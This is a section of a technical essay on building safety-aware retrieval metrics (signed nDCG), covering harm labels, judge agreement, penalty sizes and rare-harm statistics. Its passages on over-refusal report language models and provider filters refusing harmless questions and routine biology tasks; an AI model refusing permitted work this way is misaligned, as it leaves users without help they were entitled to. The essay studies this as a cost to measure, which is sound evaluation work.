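This decision makes the results worse for the scientist, which ordinary nDCG can measure if assessors label H for that person. The list A, B, H scores 0.98 for the scientist, while A, B scores only 0.72. A system that could verify its users would avoid this loss by showing H only to scientists. A metric would need separate labels for the two kinds of user to credit the system for this, and even then the values 3 and −30 would need justification.

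### The cost of blocking legitimate requests

Dangerous documents can also make assistants too cautious. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave two models harmless questions with various mixtures of harmless and harmful passages. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the questions, and Qwen 1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Llama rarely refused when all the passages were harmless, but its refusals rose steeply as the number of harmful passages increased.

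This is a second reason to give H a negative gain. H can lead the model to help with a harmful request or to refuse a harmless one. If a search for an innocent question returns A, B and H and the model refuses to answer, the user loses the benefit of A and B, but ordinary nDCG still gives the list a perfect score. The size of this penalty would depend on the model, since Llama refused more than ten times as often as Qwen. Maskey and colleagues reduced Llama's refusals to 4.3% without removing any documents, by adjusting its internal activations while it wrote. They chose the settings using part of the test data, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

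Recent tests on biology requests suggest that larger models have the problem too. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 research requests about designing proteins. The targets ranged from ordinary human proteins to toxins and proteins from dangerous organisms. Refusal rates varied from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models.

The refusal rate alone was a poor guide to whether a model could tell risky requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability with Youden's J, the share of high-risk requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing, so J doesn't reward withholding every answer, as some signed metrics do. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.79, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. But J gives equal weight to answering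 high-risk requests and refusing harmless ones. The high-risk requests in this test were also still plausible research, so a laboratory might not want a model to refuse them at all.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 routine tasks from published biology with 46 fictional ones designed to conceal a hazard, often in an attached data file. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused the routine tasks more often. Because the hazards were hidden and the routine tasks contained alarming words such as "pathogen", this doesn't show that the combinations would be more willing to help with an obvious threat.

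Most of the refusals came from the providers' filters, which blocked requests before the model processed them. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model declined only 4%. Systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the filters were reacting mainly to vocabulary. Labels based on a page's topic would have the same flaw, penalising a paper on antivenom because it mentions a toxin.

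Neither biology test used a search engine, so both measure excessive caution about requests rather than about retrieved pages. But the same trade-off applies to a retrieval metric. Wintermute and colleagues argue that no single refusal rate is right for every system, and they would hold an open consumer assistant to a different standard from a platform for verified scientists. A penalty for dangerous documents would have to vary in the same way, and a team using such a penalty would need to report how many legitimate requests its system fails to answer.

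## What a signed-gain metric for safety would have to specify

Besides giving H a negative gain, a team designing a signed metric has to decide who labels the documents, how much each kind of harm subtracts, whether the penalty shrinks with rank and how to score pages nobody has judged. Some of these decisions can change which of two systems scores higher. The calculations below use nDCGf, the form of signed nDCG that lets a system leave documents out, and the same four documents: A (gain 3), B (gain 2), N (gain 0) and H.

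### Labelling relevance and harm

Assessors should label relevance and harm separately, and the team should publish the rule that turns the two labels into a gain. A harmless document should get its relevance grade, and a harmful one should get the penalty for its level of harm, however relevant it is. This is better than subtracting harm from relevance. With subtraction, a detailed page promoting a useless cancer treatment might get 3 for relevance and lose 3 for harm, which leaves it with the same gain as N. A page that makes the same claim in passing might score −2, although it would probably mislead fewer people.

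The harm label has to describe the document in relation to the question, because a true statement can mislead. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions with "out-of-scope" statements, which are true but concern the wrong year, place or person, such as California's minimum wage in 2016 when the question is about 2015. On questions the models could answer unaided, an out-of-scope statement led them to a particular wrong answer 29% of the time, compared with 75% for a false statement supporting the same answer. An assessor who checked only for truth would miss the out-of-scope statements, which seem to deserve a penalty, though a smaller one than false statements. When asked directly, the models recognised only 62% of the out-of-scope statements as not applying to the question.

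Most teams would have to collect harm labels themselves. Amirshahi and colleagues point out that the labels in MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search questions, and in TREC's deep-learning track cover only topical relevance.

### How well judges agree on harm

Percent agreement exaggerates how well judges agree when harm is rare. If two judges each flag a random 5% of documents, they will agree on about 90% of them. Researchers therefore use statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

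Recent results cover almost that whole range. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) measured agreement between people on borderline harmful prompts. Three other studies compared people's judgments with a language model's: *IndicSafe* (2026) on safety tests in South Asian languages, *MHSafeEval* (2026) on replies from AI counsellors, and *Healthier LLMs* (2026) on answers about public health. The table also includes two sets of labels for web pages. The studies use slightly different statistics, so small differences between rows mean little.

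| What the judges assessed | Judges | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a page opposes or enables a harmful act (Nawal and colleagues) | two people | 0.77 |
| The same | person and model | 0.72 |
| Whether a page is toxic or only discusses a harmful topic (Mendu and colleagues) | two experts | 0.77 |
| Health misinformation (*IndicSafe*) | people and model | 0.70 |
| Other misinformation and conspiracy theories (*IndicSafe*) | people and model | 0.59 |
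| Borderline harmful prompts (*Paved with True Intents*) | people | 0.55 |
| Harm in counselling replies (*MHSafeEval*) | expert and model | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Factual consistency of health answers (*Healthier LLMs*) | people and model | near 0 |

Judges agree more about what a page advocates than about whether a health answer is factually correct. This supports the method of the TREC health track, where assessors recorded each page's position and the organisers compared it with a known answer.

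The reliability of model judges also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found six judges more reliable on violence than on regulated advice, such as financial advice. One of them, Command-A, gave translations of the same answers the same safety verdict 98.7% of the time on the regulated topics. But it called almost everything safe, so its agreement corrected for chance was only 0.09. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the classifier ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of answers about fraud, while WildGuard flagged 16.2%. On chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged more than WildGuard, 33% to 19%.

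Disagreement about relevance has had surprisingly little effect on how systems rank. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had new assessors relabel a TREC collection. The overlap between assessors was only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the old and new labels ranked systems in nearly the same order (correlation 0.90). Expecting the same for harm would be risky, because a single label can carry a large penalty. With H at −10, mistaking H for a neutral page raises the score of A, B, H from 0.65 to 1.00, whereas marking B down from 2 to 1 changes the score of N, A, B only from 0.68 to 0.66.

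A reasonable default is to use a model for screening and people for the final label. The model in *MHSafeEval* caught more than nine in ten of the replies that experts called harmful, which makes it suitable for screening, but it agreed with the experts too poorly overall to assign the final label. Two people should label every document the model flags, along with a random sample of the rest to estimate how many harmful documents it misses. The team should report the kappa between the two labelers for each type of harm.

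### How large the penalty should be

Suppose a system has found A, B and H but can't tell which one is harmful, so it has to return all three or none. A and B contribute 4.26 points, and H's penalty is halved because it ranks third. Returning the list is therefore better than returning nothing only if the full penalty is below 8.5. With a penalty of 10, the list scores 0.65 and an empty list scores 0.70. Whether the system should return nothing therefore depends on the penalty chosen.

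| Gain of H | A, B, H | Nothing | H, A, B | Acceptable chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 67% |
| −3 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 40% |
| −5 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 29% |
| −10 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 17% |
| −30 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 6% |

The last column expresses the penalty in terms that a doctor could discuss without knowing anything about ranking. Take a page that is probably as useful as B but might be as harmful as H. If $q$ is the chance that it is harmful and $p$ is the size of the penalty, its expected gain is

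$$2(1-q)-pq$$

This is positive as long as $q$ is below $2/(2+p)$. A team that sets H at −10 is therefore willing to show a fairly useful page with up to a 17% chance of being harmful. The team can also agree on an acceptable risk first and calculate the penalty from that. This shows what risk the team has accepted on other people's behalf, but it doesn't answer the objection that help and harm may go to different people.

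Experiments narrow the range of plausible penalties only a little. If a useful page has a gain of 3, the student decisions recorded by Pogacar and colleagues fit any penalty between about 1.3 and 5.4. By default, teams should report results at several penalties, such as 3, 10 and 30, which are one, about three and ten times the highest gain. If two systems swap ranks within that range, the team should report the penalty at which they do.

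### Whether the penalty shrinks with rank

For human readers, a metric can reasonably apply the same rank discount to misleading pages as to useful ones, since people are less likely to click on low-ranked results. Participants in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues had to scroll through all ten results before continuing, so low-ranked pages may get even less attention in ordinary searches.

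nDCG's rank discount makes less sense for dangerous pages. Moving a page from first to tenth place removes 71% of its penalty, but someone looking for instructions to build a weapon has good reason to keep scrolling. Dangerous pages should carry their full penalty at any rank above the cutoff.

The evidence on how document order affects language models is contradictory. Zhu and colleagues found that moving misleading documents up or down the search results changed the share of misled reports by at most 6 percentage points for any of their six open-source agents. But when Wang and colleagues paired a false statement with a correct one, models chose the false answer 38% of the time if the false statement came first and 4% if it came second. Amirshahi and colleagues found a slight effect in the opposite direction for GPT-4.1, and Cuconasu and colleagues found that hard distractors had the most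 effect at the start and end of the prompt.

No discount that falls steadily with rank fits all these results, so the safest default is to weight every document the model receives equally and set the cutoff at the number of documents it receives. With equal weights, A and B are worth 5 points together, so an empty list scores higher than the list A, B, H once H is below −5, instead of −8.5.

For research agents, the timing of a misleading document may matter more than its rank, and a score for a single list of results can't measure timing. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the misleading document arrived before the research began and in 44.2% when it arrived while they were gathering evidence. The rate rose sharply when it arrived just before they wrote the report.

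### What normalisation does to risky queries

A larger penalty reduces the effect of relevance on the score. The lists (A, B, N) and (N, A, B) differ by 1.37 points before normalisation. After normalisation, the gap is 0.32 if the pool contains no harmful page. Adding H to the pool at −3 shrinks the gap to 0.19, even though neither list contains H. At −10 the gap is 0.10, and at −30 it is 0.04. The average score is therefore least sensitive to relevance on the riskiest queries, where finding the best page may matter most.

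Scores also depend on how thoroughly assessors searched for harmful pages. If H, with a gain of −10, is the only harmful page in the pool, the list A, B, H scores 0.65. If assessors later find two more equally harmful pages, the worst possible list gets worse, which raises the score of A, B, H to 0.80. A team could therefore raise its scores by paying for more labelling, without changing its system.

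Using the same bounds for every query would solve this problem but make the other one worse. If the scale always ran from three documents at −10 to three at 3, the scores of the rankings (A, B, N) and (N, A, B) would differ by 0.05 on every query, including the safe ones.

The team would do better to keep nDCGf and publish more than the average. It should report queries with a harmful page in the pool separately, and give the score an empty list would get on that group. The report should also include ordinary nDCG, with harmful pages given zero gain, because it shows differences in relevance that the penalty hides. Whenever the labels change, the team has to rescore every system it wants to compare.

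### Documents nobody has judged

Ordinary nDCG usually gives an unjudged document a gain of zero, the lowest available, so any error tends to lower the system's score. Once gains can be negative, a zero can hide harm. Suppose a system returns A, B and an unjudged page. Before normalisation, the list scores 5.76 if that page is as good as A, 4.26 if it is neutral and −0.74 if it is as harmful as H at −10. Scoring the page as zero therefore gives a total much closer to the best case than to the worst.

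Unjudged pages are also unlikely to resemble judged ones. A pool labelled a year ago can't include a hoax published last week. *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* (Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues) reports that newer retrieval models returned many documents outside the pool for a collection of Covid-19 research. When assessors labelled these documents, 23% got the highest relevance grade. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for harm.

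One common alternative is to delete unjudged documents and score the rest, as Carmel and colleagues did with the web-track results. Fröbe and colleagues note that this often overestimates a system's quality. In a safety test, it would also delete any new harmful page that only the system under test had found.

Another option is to fill in the missing labels at random. Fröbe and colleagues draw each label in proportion to how often it appears in the pool or in the system's other results, and repeat this 1,000 times to get a range of likely scores. This works well for relevance but is a poor fit for harm, because the method draws only labels that the query's pool already contains. If the pool has no page labeled harmful, the method can't label any of the unjudged pages harmful.

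Upper and lower bounds are safer, but labeling an unjudged page can change the scale used to calculate them. Fröbe and colleagues give the example of a list with an unjudged page first and a marginally relevant page second. The usual upper bound is 0.63, but if the unjudged page is more relevant than the other, the true score is 1.00, because the new label also changes the ideal list. Signed metrics have the same problem with lower bounds. If H is already in the pool at −10 and the unjudged page after A and B is just as harmful, the list scores 0.65 on the old scale but 0.76 on a recalculated one. If the pool has no known harmful page, the same list scores −0.17 on the old scale and 0.65 on the recalculated one. The worst case should therefore use the recalculated scale for every system in the comparison, so that scores stay between 0 and 1.

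The best default is to label every document above the cutoff for every system compared. Two systems returning ten results each for 1,000 queries would need at most 20,000 labels, or fewer if their results overlap. If this is too expensive, the team should report the share of unlabeled documents and the score if all of them are harmful. A system that wins only when its unlabeled documents count as neutral hasn't been shown to be safer.

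### When good documents can't offset a harmful one

Summing gains and penalties assumes that good documents can make up for bad ones, which is partly true for misleading documents. When Wang and colleagues added a correct statement alongside a false one, the share of answers that followed the false one fell from 75% to 21%. For out-of-scope statements, the share fell from 29% to below 1%.

Instructions for making a nerve agent are just as usable when nine good pages appear above them. Yet with the standard discount, nine documents as good as A contribute 12.8 points, while a dangerous page in tenth place at −30 subtracts only 8.7. The penalty would have to exceed 44 for an empty list to score higher.

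A large enough penalty would make the rest of the score meaningless. If a team would accept at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm in exchange for a page like B, the formula above gives a penalty of 1,998. The scores for the rankings A, B, N and N, A, B would then differ by 0.0007.

For catastrophic harm, a hard limit on the share of result lists that contain a catastrophically harmful document works better than a negative gain. Severity should determine which documents fall under the limit, so it should cover a misleading page that recommends a fatal dose as well as accurate instructions for a weapon. Evaluators also have to count legitimate requests that get no useful document, or a system that returns nothing will always pass.

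### Harms too rare for an average

An average over 1,000 queries falls by at most 0.001 if one list goes from perfect to the worst possible. If scores on single queries have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a margin of error of about 0.02, so the drop from one catastrophic list would be too small to detect.

Counting failures is better, but a small test can find none even when the system sometimes fails. If a system fails on a share $r$ of queries, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent queries is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on $r$ of about $3/n$ (the rule of three). The table uses the exact formula.

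| Queries without a failure | The failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The small numbers are realistic. The 2021 health track scored 32 queries. Even the full version of *RAG-Safety-Bench* has only seven questions about radiological weapons out of 987, compared with 304 about explosives, so those seven would barely affect the overall failure rate.

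Comparing two systems takes far more queries than checking one. A team would need about 23,500 queries for each system to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 at the usual 5% significance level. The queries must also be independent. Wang and colleagues sorted their 959 questions into 489 groups of related questions and treated each group as a unit when estimating uncertainty. A team that generates 3,000 queries from 100 templates may have much less evidence than 3,000 independent queries would provide.

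Testing extra queries from risky areas, such as data voids or drug doses, helps find failures. If risky queries make up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 3,000 will contain only about 30 of them. A separate sample of 3,000 risky queries with no failures would put an upper bound of 0.1% on that group's failure rate. That sample wouldn't measure failures in the other 99% of traffic, so the team needs to report each group separately and weight the results by share of real use when combining them.

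These limits also rise if the judge misses harmful lists. If it catches only 80% of them, detecting no failures in 3,000 queries gives a limit of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. The judge can also raise false alarms, which people would have to check. Nawal and colleagues tested a classifier on assistants' answers and found a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%. At that rate, 3,000 harmless answers would produce at least 630 false alarms.

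### Checking the score against measured harm

Before relying on a signed metric, a team should check that lower-scoring lists lead to worse decisions or answers. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting right, wrong and missing answers together. When they told models to use only statements that applied to the question, out-of-scope statements misled the models about half as often, but mainly because the models more often declined to answer. Accuracy fell even when the correct statement was present.

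The test also needs a condition with no documents, because an empty list is the point where help and harm balance in the metric. Amirshahi and colleagues' published results for GPT-4.1 allow a small check of this kind. The table covers general health questions whose wording leaned towards the truth, with the most damaging set of altered documents. It gives each helpful page 3 points and each altered one −10, without a rank discount. The last column subtracts points only for the worst document in the list, which would suit a model that a single misleading page can fully mislead.

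| Documents | Right answers | Sum of all gains | Only the worst page charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 helpful, 2 altered | 100% | 4 | 14 |
| none | 92.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 helpful, 1 altered | 39% to 45% | −7 | −7 |
| 2 helpful, 8 altered | 4% | −74 | −4 |

The plain sum puts the four cases in the right order for any penalty between 3 and 12. Subtracting only for the worst page reverses the last two. With a penalty of 30, the sum would score the list with eight helpful pages below an empty one, although that list improved the model's answers. These results come from only one model and 27 questions. In the single-page comparison for the same model, the loss was 5.5 times the gain, which would suggest a penalty of about 16. A larger experiment of the same design could settle both how penalties add up and how large they should be. The team should choose the penalty using half of the queries and test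 it on the other half.

Outcomes can also show how many levels of harm a scale needs. Nawal and colleagues sorted pages into five levels, from strongly opposing a harmful act to directly enabling it. The models' average harmfulness scores across these levels were 2.25, 2.73, 2.71, 2.71 and 2.91. The three middle levels had nearly the same effect, so giving them separate penalties would not improve the prediction.

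### A specification and a worked report

Put together, the defaults are:

| Choice | Default |
|---|---|
| Labels | Judge relevance and harm separately for each query and type of user; harm replaces relevance |
| Judges | A model screens; two people label what it flags and a sample of the rest; report kappa |
| Penalty | Report results at one, about three and ten times the highest gain |
| Discount | For people, the usual discount on misleading pages and none on dangerous ones; for models, equal weights |
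| Normalisation | nDCGf, with ordinary nDCG and the empty-list score beside it |
| Unjudged documents | Label everything above the cutoff, or report the worst case |
| Offsetting | Allow it for misleading documents; set a separate limit for catastrophic ones |
| Rare harms | Report failures and their upper limit for each group of queries |
| Validation | Compare scores with right, wrong and missing answers, including a test with no documents |

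Suppose two search engines for human readers, X and Y, each answer 1,000 queries. For 900 safe queries, the pool contains A, B and harmless pages like N. For the other 100, which are risky, it also contains H, a misleading page. X always puts A and B first, but on the risky queries it puts H third, while Y returns only A and B. On half of the safe queries, Y puts a neutral page between A and B. On ten of the other safe queries, Y puts an unjudged page third, which most rows of the table count as neutral.

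| Measure, with a cutoff of 3 | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nDCG | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| nDCGf, H at −3 | 0.979 | 0.972 |
| nDCGf, H at −10 | 0.965 | 0.972 |
| nDCGf, H at −30 | 0.956 | 0.972 |
| H at −10, unjudged pages counted as equally harmful | 0.965 | 0.969 |
| H at −10, the 100 risky queries only | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| An empty list on those queries | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lists with a known misleading page | 10% | 0% |
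| Lists with a known catastrophic page | 0 | 0 |
| Upper limit on the catastrophic rate, if unjudged pages are safe | 0.3% | 0.3% |

By ordinary nDCG, X has a perfect score and Y scores slightly lower. With H set to −10, Y scores higher than X, and on the risky queries X scores lower than a system that shows nothing. Y still leads if we assume the worst about its ten unjudged pages, but under the same assumption 22 unjudged pages would have erased its lead. Neither system has shown a catastrophic page, but 1,000 queries are too few to rule out a rate of 1 in 500 for either.

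The two systems tie when H is about −5.3. By the earlier formula, that means accepting a 27% chance of harm in exchange for a page as useful as B. A team should prefer X only if it would accept a higher risk than that.
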